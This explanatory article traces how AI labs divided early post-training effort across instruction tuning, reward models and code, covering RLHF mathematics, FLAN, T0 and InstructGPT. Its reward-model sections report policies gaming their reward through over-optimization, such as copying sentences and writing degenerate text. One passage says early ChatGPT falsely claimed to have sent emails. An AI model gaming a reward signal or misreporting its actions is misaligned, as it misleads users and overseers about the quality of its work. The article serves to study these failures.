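# How AI labs divided their effort in early post-training: instruction following, reward models and code

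## What is post-training, and what did labs have to share out?

Post-training is the training a language model receives after it has learned to predict text. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text, given the pieces before it, and writes by choosing one piece after another. It gains most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, when it is trained on a very large collection of web pages, books and computer code. The result is called a base model. It can continue almost any text, but it has not yet been trained to do what a user asks.

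Between about 2017 and 2023, the companies that build such models, usually called labs, had several ways to close that gap. They could train a model on written instructions and answers, have it learn from people's judgments of which output was better, or train it on program code. Each method needed different resources, and no lab had enough to pursue them all at once.

### A model that continues text

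OpenAI deliberately left post-training out of GPT-3. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained a network with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 300 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. They wanted to see how many tasks one model could do with no further training, so users had to describe the task in the text they gave the model. A user who wanted a French translation could type a few dozen English sentences, each with its French version, and then one more English sentence, which made a French sentence the most likely continuation.

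A bare instruction worked less well. OpenAI's January 2022 announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, includes the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 continued with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old" and then with similar requests about relativity, the big bang and evolution. This was a reasonable prediction, because a line like that on the web could easily come from a list of exercises, where the next line would be another exercise. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further, produced a sentence about people who went to the moon and sent back pictures.

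Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, used the same example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) to distinguish predicting the next word from doing the task a user has in mind. The base model did not necessarily lack the ability to do the task, but it was unreliable. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 what a certain list in a short program was for, and it produced four multiple-choice options with no answer. They had picked that prompt to illustrate this behavior, and they noted that GPT-3 does answer the question about half the time.

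### Imitation, comparison and reward

John Schulman, who led OpenAI's post-training team in 2024, described pretraining and post-training to Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*. He said pretraining produces a model that can generate anything resembling a web page, in any number of personas. Post-training, he said, targets a narrower range of behaviour, usually that of a helpful assistant, and has the different objective of producing outputs that people like and find useful.

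The simplest way to do this is with more imitation. A demonstration is an answer that a person writes for the model to copy, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is training on prompts paired with such answers. For a prompt x and a demonstration with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training adjusts the model to raise the sum log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + …, making each token of the demonstration more probable given everything before it. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) gives this as the standard objective. Pretraining maximises the same kind of sum over whole documents, so the main change is the text the model imitates.

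In a comparison, a rater paid by the lab judges which of two outputs is better, without writing anything. Because a preference alone does not specify which words the model should produce, labs turned to reinforcement learning. The model generates outputs, some procedure scores them, and training makes the high-scoring outputs more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a second model that has learned from many comparisons to predict what raters prefer. The score can also be a checkable reward, which comes from an automatic test and needs no rater, such as running a program to see whether it gives the right result.

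From these parts the labs built three lines of work:

- **Instruction tuning** is SFT on many different tasks phrased as instructions. Researchers used it to stop models from continuing a request when they should have carried it out.
- **Reward modelling from human preferences** was for qualities that people recognise when they see them but cannot write down as a formula, such as a helpful answer or a good summary.
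- **Training for code** was for the weakness of general text models at writing programs that actually run, and Codex, OpenAI's model of 2021, is the best-known early case.

A lab could combine the three. OpenAI's RLHF started from a model that had already been through SFT, and all three could start from the same base model. A lab therefore had to decide how much of each to do, and in what order.

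### Four scarce resources

**Compute** is the easiest resource to measure. The usual unit in this period was the petaflop/s-day, which is 10^15 operations per second for one day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 operations. OpenAI's 2018 analysis of computing trends, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, counts two operations for each multiply-and-add, then triples that because training computes a prediction and then works backwards to correct the parameters. This comes to roughly six operations per parameter per token. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the method gives about 3.15 × 10^23 operations, or some 3,650 petaflop/s-days. Ouyang and colleagues report 3,640.

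**Rater hours**, the time people spend writing, ranking or judging outputs, run short quickly. Ouyang and colleagues had just one contractor judge each comparison in most cases, citing cost, although several judgments per comparison would have shown where raters disagreed.

**Researcher time** is harder to measure because papers seldom report it. Researchers have to write the instructions for raters, build the training software and work out why a run failed. At OpenAI they also answered raters' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and they kept the group of contractors to about 40 people so that they could stay in close contact with them. More raters would have produced more labels, but supervising them would have taken more time from the researchers, who had the least to spare.

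The fourth resource is **a place in a product**. According to Fortune (2022), OpenAI's only commercial product in January 2022 was its API, which let paying customers send text to a model from their own software. An API can offer several models but only one default, and that month OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default after more than a year of beta testing. This was the first time the company had applied its alignment research to its product.

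A method already used in a product also had an advantage over one still in the research group, because it got some of its training data from customers almost free. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their prompts from customers who had tried an earlier InstructGPT model on the API's test page. Before that model existed, they had to pay contractors to invent prompts, since people did not often type plain instructions into the ordinary GPT-3.

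### Why one method can be both cheap and expensive

The amount of each resource a method needs depends on different things. Compute depends on the size of the model and how many tokens it reads or generates. Rater hours depend on how many answers or judgments the method needs and how long each one takes. Researcher time depends mostly on how many parts the method has and how easily they break, so using ten times as much data does not require ten times as much debugging.

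Supervised training on demonstrations took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of compute for the largest InstructGPT model, about 0.13% of what GPT-3's pretraining had taken. That figure doesn't include the work of the contractors, who had to write each of their demonstrations themselves.

Reinforcement learning against the reward model took 60 petaflop/s-days, twelve times as much as supervised fine-tuning, partly because the model has to generate new answers during training and other models have to process them. A rater's work looks lighter at this stage, since choosing between finished answers usually takes less effort than writing one, but researchers have more to do because they must train a reward model and keep the reinforcement learning run stable. Together, the two stages used less than 2% of the compute used for pretraining. OpenAI suggested that so little was enough because the procedure "unlocks"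 abilities that GPT-3 already had and teaches it few new ones.

Labs could also avoid paying for demonstrations. Google's FLAN and the open research project T0, both from 2021, saved many hours of rater work by rephrasing existing academic datasets, which already contained answers, as instructions. But OpenAI thought academic tasks did not fully represent what customers used a model for. Code needs even less work from raters, because programmers have already published a great deal of it and a computer can run tests quickly, so the main expenses are compute and engineering.

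Sometimes the scarce resource is someone to notice a fault. Schulman told Patel that early versions of ChatGPT would claim to have sent an email or called a car, which they could not do. He recalled that about 30 examples of the model explaining its limits corrected the behaviour, even for abilities the examples did not mention. Thirty examples required very little rater time or compute, but someone still had to find the problem and work out what the examples should contain.

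### The main papers and releases

Researchers developed most of these methods before labs were selling chatbots. Manning's textbook chapter *A Tiny History of RLHF* divides the history into three periods: learning from preferences up to 2018, human preferences applied to language models from 2019 to 2022, and the ChatGPT era since then. The table covers the first two periods and the opening months of the third. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it appears in the table from that year.

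| Date | Lab | Paper or release |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | OpenAI and DeepMind | Paper on learning a reward from human comparisons, in Atari games and simulated robotics |
| July 2017 | OpenAI | Paper on PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind most early RLHF |
| September 2019 | OpenAI | First paper on RLHF for language models |
| May 2020 | OpenAI | GPT-3 paper |
| September 2020 | OpenAI | Paper on summarising text with RLHF |
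| January 2021 | OpenAI | First InstructGPT models on the API, in beta |
| July 2021 | OpenAI | Codex paper |
| September 2021 | Google | FLAN paper on instruction tuning |
| October 2021 | BigScience, an open research collaboration | T0 paper on instruction tuning |
| December 2021 | Anthropic | Paper on a general language assistant as a testbed for alignment |
| December 2021 | OpenAI | WebGPT paper, on answering questions with a web browser |
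| January 2022 | OpenAI | InstructGPT models as the API's default |
| March 2022 | OpenAI | InstructGPT paper |
| November 2022 | OpenAI | ChatGPT |
| December 2022 | Anthropic | Constitutional AI paper, on feedback from a model in place of some human feedback |
| February 2023 | Meta | LLaMA |
| March 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 |

### A name that came later

Hardly anyone in the first two-thirds of that table would have described their job as post-training. The common word was fine-tuning, which had a narrow meaning in 2020. Brown and colleagues defined it as updating a pretrained model on a labelled dataset for one particular task, typically with thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) describes how the practice broadened. Researchers at first trained a separate model on each task's data. Around 2018 they began to pretrain one model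 and fine-tune it for each task, and then pretraining grew to make up almost all of training. They later added a new stage of SFT and reinforcement learning to align the model with what people wanted. Ouyang and colleagues, working in the middle of this change, still wrote of "fine-tuning" and identified their paper as a project of OpenAI's Alignment team.

Lambert dates the shift of attention to "post-training" to 2024, when recipes had gained so many stages that RLHF looked like one tool among several. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (July 2024) already treats pre-training and post-training as a pair. Recipes have kept changing since then, and *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes labs that now train many specialist models and merge them back into one.

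OpenAI's organisation chart followed a similar course. In a September 2024 farewell note, which appears in Neowin's *OpenAI leadership shakeup*, Barret Zoph wrote that he had joined "right before ChatGPT" and had helped to build the post-training team "from scratch" with Schulman and others. If he is right, OpenAI had no post-training team when it made Codex or InstructGPT, and probably no separate budget for one either.

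Any account of how labs divided their effort therefore has to be pieced together from papers, interviews and reporting, all of which have gaps. Papers are most reliable on the compute used for a finished model and much vaguer on totals. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their data and training runs, including failed experiments, cost "a fraction" of what GPT-3 had cost, but they gave no sum of money and didn't mention salaries. Participants like Zoph and Schulman know what the papers omit, but they were speaking in 2024, when it was already clear which projects had succeeded.

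Outsiders have tried to estimate what labs spent. In his newsletter, Interconnects, Lambert guessed that post-training cost Meta far less than $1 million for the first LLaMA in early 2023, $10–20 million for Llama 2 a few months later, and over $50 million for Llama 3.1 in 2024, when the team had about 200 people. He based these guesses mainly on headcount and the price of data. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates OpenAI's spending on compute, has to assume how long a training run lasted and what an hour on a chip cost. For one recent model, it assumed 90 to 165 days and $1.50 to $3 an hour. Those two ranges alone can change the estimate by a factor of almost four.

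## How does a reward model turn human preferences into training?

A comparison shows only which of two outputs a rater prefers, but reinforcement learning requires a numerical score for every output the model writes during training, and a single run can produce a million outputs. The reward model supplies these scores using only the computation needed to run a neural network.

### From a choice to a score

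Suppose that every output has a hidden score r, and that its strength in a contest is exp(r). The chance that output A beats output B is A's share of their combined strength:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives the right-hand form, the logistic function of the difference in scores, written σ(r(A) − r(B)). Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper, and chess Elo ratings use a similar idea. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied it to modern reinforcement learning, and the later work on language models kept it.

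Training needs a loss, a number that is large when the reward model predicts the rater's choice badly. The pairwise loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the choice the rater actually made:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Suppose a reward model gives two summaries scores of 1.2 and 0.2. The difference is 1, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.73 that a rater will prefer the higher-scoring summary. If the rater does prefer it, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31, and training widens the gap between the scores. If the rater prefers the other summary, the loss is −log 0.27, or about 1.31, and training pushes the scores toward the opposite order. The strength of the push equals the probability that the model had assigned to the summary the rater rejected, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. A judgment that the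 model already predicted with high probability therefore changes it little.

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores. Scores of 5.2 and 4.2 give the same loss as scores of 1 and 0, so researchers have to choose a zero point. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) sets zero at the average score of summaries written by people. Its reward model is a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number instead of a probability for each possible next token.

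### The reward and its penalty

Researchers call the model in training the policy. For a language model, one episode consists of a prompt, an output and a reward. The obvious plan would be to train the policy to get the highest possible r. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, subtracted a penalty first, and Stiennon's team did the same:

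R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the output, π(y | x) is the probability the policy gives that output, π₀(y | x) is the probability the model gave it before reinforcement learning, and β is a number the researchers choose. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. Stiennon and colleagues set β to 0.05 in their main runs, so an output that the policy had made 20 times more probable would lose 0.05 × log 20, or about 0.15 points.

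Without the r term, nothing would favour a good summary over a mediocre one that resembles the training data. The penalty discourages the policy from collapsing into a single kind of answer and keeps its outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. When Ziegler and colleagues left out the penalty in a test that rewarded positive sentiment, the policy wrote "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

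In the same project, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the error also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the policy kept writing natural language while training pushed it toward the lowest-rated content. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the policy soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found the problem only after training had finished.

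The smaller β is, the more the reward model's scores change the policy. For a given β, the best possible policy gives each output a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β). If the summaries scored 1.2 and 0.2 were equally probable at the start, a β of 1 would make the better one 2.7 times as probable as the other, which matches the reward model's odds of 73 to 27. With β at 0.05, the ratio would be exp(20), or about 485 million to one, so a modest and possibly mistaken preference would become a near-certainty. Real training stops well short of that optimum, as Ziegler's team found after two million episodes.

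### Games and simulated robots

Christiano and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, were interested in tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but can't demonstrate it or write a formula for it. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of a task and watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips. They picked the clip in which better things happened, taking three to five seconds on average. The reward model scored every moment of a clip, and the pairwise formula compared the totals. The formula also assumed a 10% chance that the rater had answered at random, since people make some mistakes even when the better clip is obvious.

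On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons performed close to the level of agents trained on the true reward. On seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons, the results were more mixed. The agents matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some games, but on Qbert they never learned to pass the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The method also worked where no reward function existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which the researchers made in less than an hour.

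"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" estimated that one Atari run cost about $25 in computing and that 5,000 labels cost about $36, for five hours' work at the US minimum wage. Because the two costs were already similar, the paper concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring little benefit.

The timing of the labels mattered as much as their number, and people had to keep giving feedback as the agent changed. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training, the reward model learned only part of the goal. On Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless volleys.

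### What raters rewarded in text

Ziegler and colleagues extended the method to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, using a version with 774 million parameters. Raters hired through the data company Scale AI chose the best of four outputs, which gave several judgments for each reading of a prompt (InstructGPT's raters later made even more judgments per reading). The method needed only 5,000 comparisons for simple matters of style. Raters then preferred the trained model's continuations of book passages to the original model's 88% of the time when judging for positive sentiment and 86% of the time when judging for vivid description.

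Summaries were harder, and with 60,000 labels the policy became what the researchers called a "smart copier". It copied whole sentences 71% of the time when summarising Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles, though it usually skipped opening remarks such as greetings. The policy did well by the project's own measure, since raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles, but they preferred the even simpler method of copying the first three sentences of the text.

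The researchers wanted good summaries. Their instructions asked raters to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, they judged 26 of the policy's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries accurate, against 8 and 19 for a supervised model that paraphrased more and often got facts wrong. Accuracy explains some of the preference for copying, but not why raters preferred copied summaries to ones written by people. Ziegler's team suspected that some raters mostly checked for copying because it is quick to see whether a sentence appears in the original, which let them get through more work.

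Two researchers picked the same output out of four about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. On Reddit summaries, a researcher and a rater agreed far less often (46% according to the paper's main text, 38% according to its appendix). The reward model had learned to reward copying because the raters did, and the policy had learned to copy, so more training would only have made it copy more reliably.

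The fast pace of data collection made the problem harder to catch. Raters labelled outputs while the policy trained, so by the time Scale identified a poor rater, the reward model could already have trained on some of that person's judgments. A bug in any part of the system also stopped everything else. Ziegler's team planned to work in batches from then on, collecting comparisons, training the reward model and then the policy, and only then collecting more comparisons.

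### Summaries that people preferred

Stiennon and colleagues did this for Reddit summaries and put much more work into the raters. They made many comparisons themselves before they wrote the instructions, gave each new rater paid training and dismissed the weakest performers. Raters had to write down what they thought a summary meant before they saw the post, which exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post would miss. The final dataset had 64,832 comparisons.

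On a sample that both groups had judged, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Across the whole training set, raters agreed with researchers about 73% of the time. The large gap between raters and researchers had gone, although these figures are not directly comparable with Ziegler's because a random choice between two summaries agrees half the time. Taking the majority view of three raters raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77% on the comparisons where the team could test it, but the team usually paid for only one judgment per pair so that it could cover more pairs.

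In the main comparison, raters chose between a model's summary of a Reddit post and the one the post's author had written. They preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback 61% of the time. They preferred those of a supervised model ten times its size, which had learned to imitate the users' summaries, 43% of the time.

Some of this advantage came from length. The feedback models wrote longer summaries, which can cover more of a post, so the researchers used a statistical model to estimate what raters would have preferred at equal length. This adjustment lowered the feedback models' scores by about five percentage points, but the larger one, with 6.7 billion parameters, still won about 65% of the time. The reward model was also biased towards longer summaries. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model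 chose the better version 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for human judges.

According to the paper's limitations section, reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days, where one GPU-day is a single graphics processor running for a day. Raters spent thousands of hours comparing summaries, and quality control took much of the researchers' time. The team did not have the resources to spend a similar number of rater hours on high-quality demonstrations for comparison. Its supervised models learned from summaries that Reddit users had written for free, so the 61% and 43% figures do not show which method gives better results for the same money.

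### How far one judgment goes

A reward model lets a lab collect a set of human judgments once and use them throughout training, instead of having a rater judge the policy's work in every episode.

| Project | Human comparisons | Training run | Training per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari | 5,500 | 50 million time steps | about 9,100 steps |
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | 60,000 | 2 million episodes | about 33 episodes |
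| Stiennon and colleagues | 64,832 | 1 million episodes | about 15 episodes |

The first row is on a different scale from the others because a time step in a game is a fraction of a second of play, while an episode is a whole summary. At the frame rate Christiano's team used, 50 million steps come to more than 900 hours of play, and the raters gave about five hours of their time. Stiennon's team would have needed about fifteen times as many judgments as they collected to judge each of the million episodes directly. Comparing summaries also took much longer than comparing clips. Even 2,000 hours spread over 64,832 comparisons would be nearly two minutes each, while a comparison of clips took a few seconds.

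Human judgments can also be reused in later runs. Stiennon's team trained each new reward model on all the labels they had collected so far, so the 10,790 comparisons used for the first model were also used for every later one. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, needs new compute for every run.

A reward model reduces the need for human labels only while the policy's outputs resemble those the raters have compared. Once the outputs differ too much, the reward model's scores become unreliable and the lab has to collect new judgments. How soon this happens depends on the task. In Ziegler's experiments on writing style, labels on the original model's outputs worked as well as labels collected throughout training. For Reddit summaries, raters preferred the policy trained with labels collected throughout training about two-thirds of the time.

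Reward models improve slowly as they are trained on more human comparisons. In Stiennon's experiments, doubling the number of comparisons raised the model's accuracy by about 1.1%. By the end, another gain of that size would have required buying about 65,000 more comparisons.

### When the score rises and quality falls

If training continues after the reward model is no longer reliable, the policy's score keeps rising while its outputs get worse. Researchers call this over-optimization. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

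Stiennon and colleagues tested for overoptimization by training a series of policies against an early reward model with weaker and weaker KL penalties, and asking raters to compare the results with human-written summaries. A little optimization improved the summaries, but more made them worse, even though the reward model predicted further gains. With the weakest penalties, raters tended to dislike the summaries that the reward model scored highly. For a post about a broken fridge, the heavily optimized policy's summary began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" The policy used almost the same phrases to summarize a post by a man who wanted to take up gymnastics. Its KL divergence from its starting point was about 250, compared with 18 and 14 for the paper's two main policies.

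It would have taken a huge number of human judgments to measure how output quality changes as a policy is optimized against a reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those pairs. When they optimized policies against the proxies, the gold score rose at first and later fell.

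For reinforcement learning, a simple formula fitted the gold score well:

gold score = d (a − b log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks where its slope is zero, at log d = a/b − 1, so a smaller b lets training go further before it does harm. Larger proxies had a smaller b. Larger policies started out better and gained less, but they began to get worse at about the same d.

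In these experiments, proxy reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times was no better than going through them once. So although a trained reward model can score any number of outputs, a lab can't make it much better by reusing the comparisons it has already paid for.

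Gao and colleagues also calculated what a lab would gain by splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each. If a and b stay constant across rounds, the final gold score rises by b × d × log k. Each doubling of the number of rounds therefore adds the same amount to the score, and every round requires another batch of labels.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found less benefit in the KL penalty than its designers had hoped for. In its experiments, the penalty worked like early stopping. It kept the policy closer to its starting point, but the gold score at any given distance was no better than without it. The paper warned that this result could depend heavily on training settings. A larger limitation is that the gold model itself only imitates raters. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model's labels but cannot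 show whether those labels reflect what anyone wanted, so it would have counted Ziegler's copying policy as a success.

### Best-of-n: paying at the moment of use

A lab can also use a reward model without reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. The model needs no further training, but each reply takes n times as much compute to generate.

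In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) compared the two approaches directly. They gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser in which it could search, follow links and quote passages, and had it answer questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. They trained it to use the browser on about 6,000 demonstrations. They also collected about 21,500 comparisons of finished answers and trained the final reward models on about 16,000 of them. The model had to support its answers with quotations because raters can check a claim against a quoted source much more easily than they can research it from scratch. The researchers warned that this also rewards a model for picking sources that raters will find convincing, even if those sources are unrepresentative.

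When a reward model was used to select the best of 64 answers from a full-sized GPT-3 trained only on demonstrations, people preferred the chosen answer to a single answer from the same GPT-3 model 68% of the time. Reinforcement learning against the same reward model produced answers that people preferred 58% of the time, and combining the two methods was hardly better than best-of-64 alone. People preferred the best-of-64 system's answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to attract common misconceptions, 75% of the system's answers were true, but only 54% were both true and informative.

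Nakano and colleagues offered several explanations for the gap. With 64 attempts, the system can visit many more websites and judge in hindsight which visit was useful. Best-of-n also has no sensitive training settings to tune, and the reward model had been trained on few outputs from reinforcement learning. Best-of-n also stays close to the original model. Its KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is only about 3.2 for n = 64. However, KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing methods. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning moved much further from the original model for the same improvement and eventually reached a higher gold score. Best-of-n can over-optimize too, and its gold score follows a different curve, d (a − b d), which the team worked out from samples of up to 1,000 answers and then confirmed with 60,000.

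The choice between the methods depends partly on how many people will use the model. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute once, during training, and afterwards each reply takes the same compute as before. Best-of-64 needs almost no setup, but it multiplies the compute for generating every reply by 64, so it suits a research project with a few thousand test questions much better than a product with millions of users. Nakano's team found reinforcement learning useful when compute for generating replies was limited.

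### Reward models since then

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, describes over-optimization as still a problem, and one that is consistent across training methods and model sizes. It appears even in direct preference optimization, a later method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, and it can begin before the first pass through the data is complete. The survey also covers experiments by Wolf and colleagues, who retrained reward models on updated feedback over several rounds. This slowed over-optimization, but each round brought less improvement than the one before, which is broadly consistent with Gao's formula.

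*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains that even a reward model that is right about most outputs can overrate a few. Training the policy to get high scores pushes it towards those few. The reward model therefore needs to be reliable on the outputs that training favors, which a test on ordinary comparisons does not measure. For this reason, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises labs to check a finished system against new human judgments not used in its training, however high its reward score.

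Nobody has yet worked out how much optimization a given number of comparisons can support. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao's team varied the number but found no clear law for it. The paper treats the supply of comparisons and how far the policy moves from its starting point as two separate budgets. This is a step towards a law that a lab could use to work out how many comparisons to buy before it starts training.

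## What did it take to make a model follow instructions?

Labs found two ways to turn a base model into one that carries out requests. Google and the BigScience collaboration rewrote public datasets as instructions and trained models on them. OpenAI paid people to write and rank answers to the kinds of requests its customers sent. Both methods took little compute compared with pretraining. They differed mainly in where the data came from, which strongly affected what the finished models were good at.

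### Public datasets rewritten as instructions

Researchers in language processing had spent years building labelled datasets for narrow tasks. A common one was natural language inference, where each record is a pair of sentences with a label for whether the first implies the second. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) took 62 public datasets and wrote ten templates for each. A template puts a record into words, for instance by giving the first sentence and asking whether the second follows from it, and the label becomes the answer. Up to three templates per dataset reversed the task, such as by asking the model to write a film review instead of labelling one as positive or negative. Four of the researchers set up all the tasks, using about 620 templates in total.

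Training LaMDA-PT, a Google base model with 137 billion parameters, on this mixture produced FLAN. The team used at most 30,000 examples from any one dataset so that the largest datasets would not dominate the training data.

BigScience spread the prompt writing more widely. For *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021), 36 people at 24 institutions answered an open call for prompts. Anyone with at least three accepted datasets became a co-author. The collection grew to 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets. The organisers encouraged variety, and one contributor, writing for a dataset of paraphrased questions, posed as a Quora administrator asking whether to merge two posts. The team then trained an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 on 39 of the datasets and called it T0.

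### Tests that a program could mark

Because every record came with an answer, a program could score the results. But a model might do well only on the types of task it was trained on, so both teams kept whole types out of training. Wei's team sorted their datasets into twelve clusters and trained a separate model for each cluster they tested. To test natural language inference, for example, they trained a version of FLAN without any inference data. BigScience held out four types of task at once, so it could test all four on a single model.

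For questions with a fixed set of answers, BigScience counted the permitted answer that T0 gave the highest probability as its choice. Wei and colleagues thought this imperfect because a model may spread its probability over many ways of saying yes, so they listed the permitted answers at the end of the prompt and let FLAN write its reply. Both methods work for questions with one right answer, but neither measures the quality of open-ended writing such as a cover letter.

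With no worked examples in the prompt, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when it used its best templates. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets with a sixteenth of the parameters. When Wei's team removed the instructions from FLAN's training data, the model did substantially worse on unfamiliar tasks.

Instruction tuning helped least on tasks that already amounted to continuing a text. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven such tasks. T0's median accuracy on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most likely ending to a short passage, rose from 34% to 58% when BigScience removed the instructions from the prompt.

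The two teams got opposite results for small models. In Google's experiments, instruction tuning made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unseen tasks, perhaps because the training tasks used up their capacity. T0's recipe improved a model with only 3 billion. Sanh and colleagues left open why the results differed but suggested two possible reasons: T5 had learned mainly by filling gaps in text, which may be better preparation, and their prompts were more varied.

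### What the public route cost in compute

FLAN's instruction tuning took about 60 hours on 128 cores of Google's TPU chips and used fewer than 2% as many training steps as pretraining. It ran for 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens, or about 246 million tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that comes to roughly 2.3 petaflop/s-days, a figure calculated from the settings, not published by Google.

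One training run of T0 took 27 hours on 512 TPU cores. T5's pretraining took 528 hours on 1,024 cores, so the T0 run used about 2.6% as many core-hours. The BigScience team also reported that all their training runs, including preliminary tests left out of the paper, took 270 hours, a total that labs usually omit. This was ten times as long as the finished run and used about a quarter as many core-hours as T5's pretraining.

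### From 62 datasets to 1,836 tasks

Google's next version, in 2022, was much larger, with 1,836 tasks. It combined FLAN's data with the BigScience prompts, Super-Natural Instructions, and new sets for reasoning, dialogue and programming. Google used it to train Flan-PaLM from PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters.

In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) tested which parts of the recipe mattered. They trained the same 3-billion-parameter T5 on different collections and tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. With no worked examples in the prompt, the model trained on the new collection scored 50.3%, against 46.1% with the BigScience prompts and 41.4% with the original FLAN data. OPT-IML-Max, a 175-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained on about 2,000 tasks, scored 49.1%.

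Much of the gain came from details that took little effort. Without the templates that swap a task's input and output, the score fell from 50.3% to 41.7%, and without careful balancing of the sources it fell to 45.4%. Including worked examples in a tenth of the training prompts improved results by more than two points, even on prompts that had none. OpenAI had also mixed prompts with and without examples for InstructGPT but hadn't examined the choice, which Longpre and colleagues called underappreciated. Each doubling of the number of training tasks improved performance on unseen tasks by about the same amount, and only the smallest model peaked before the full set of 1,836 tasks.

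Researchers therefore did most of the human work on the public route. They had to find datasets, write templates and test mixtures, but nobody had to write or judge answers one by one.

### InstructGPT: demonstrations

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI began by hiring about 40 contractors as raters through Scale AI and the freelance site Upwork. A screening test required candidates to flag sensitive text and rank outputs much as the researchers did, with a rough cutoff of 75% agreement, and to write good answers to delicate prompts. During training, the contractors put helpfulness to the user first, but for the final evaluations OpenAI told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

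The contractors' first job was to write demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning. They also wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 prompts in the training set, and customers supplied the other 1,430. In the later stages, customers supplied most of the prompts. The training set had fewer distinct instructions than prompts because OpenAI reused instructions with different sets of worked examples.

The demonstrations were short. Half of those for prompts the contractors wrote themselves had 18 tokens or fewer, about the length of a sentence. The full set, including the validation data, came to about 620,000 tokens, while GPT-3 was pretrained on 300 billion. OpenAI trained the model on the demonstrations for 16 passes. After the first pass, the model got worse at predicting demonstrations it had not seen, which is the usual sign to stop training, but raters liked its outputs better with more training.

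### InstructGPT: rankings

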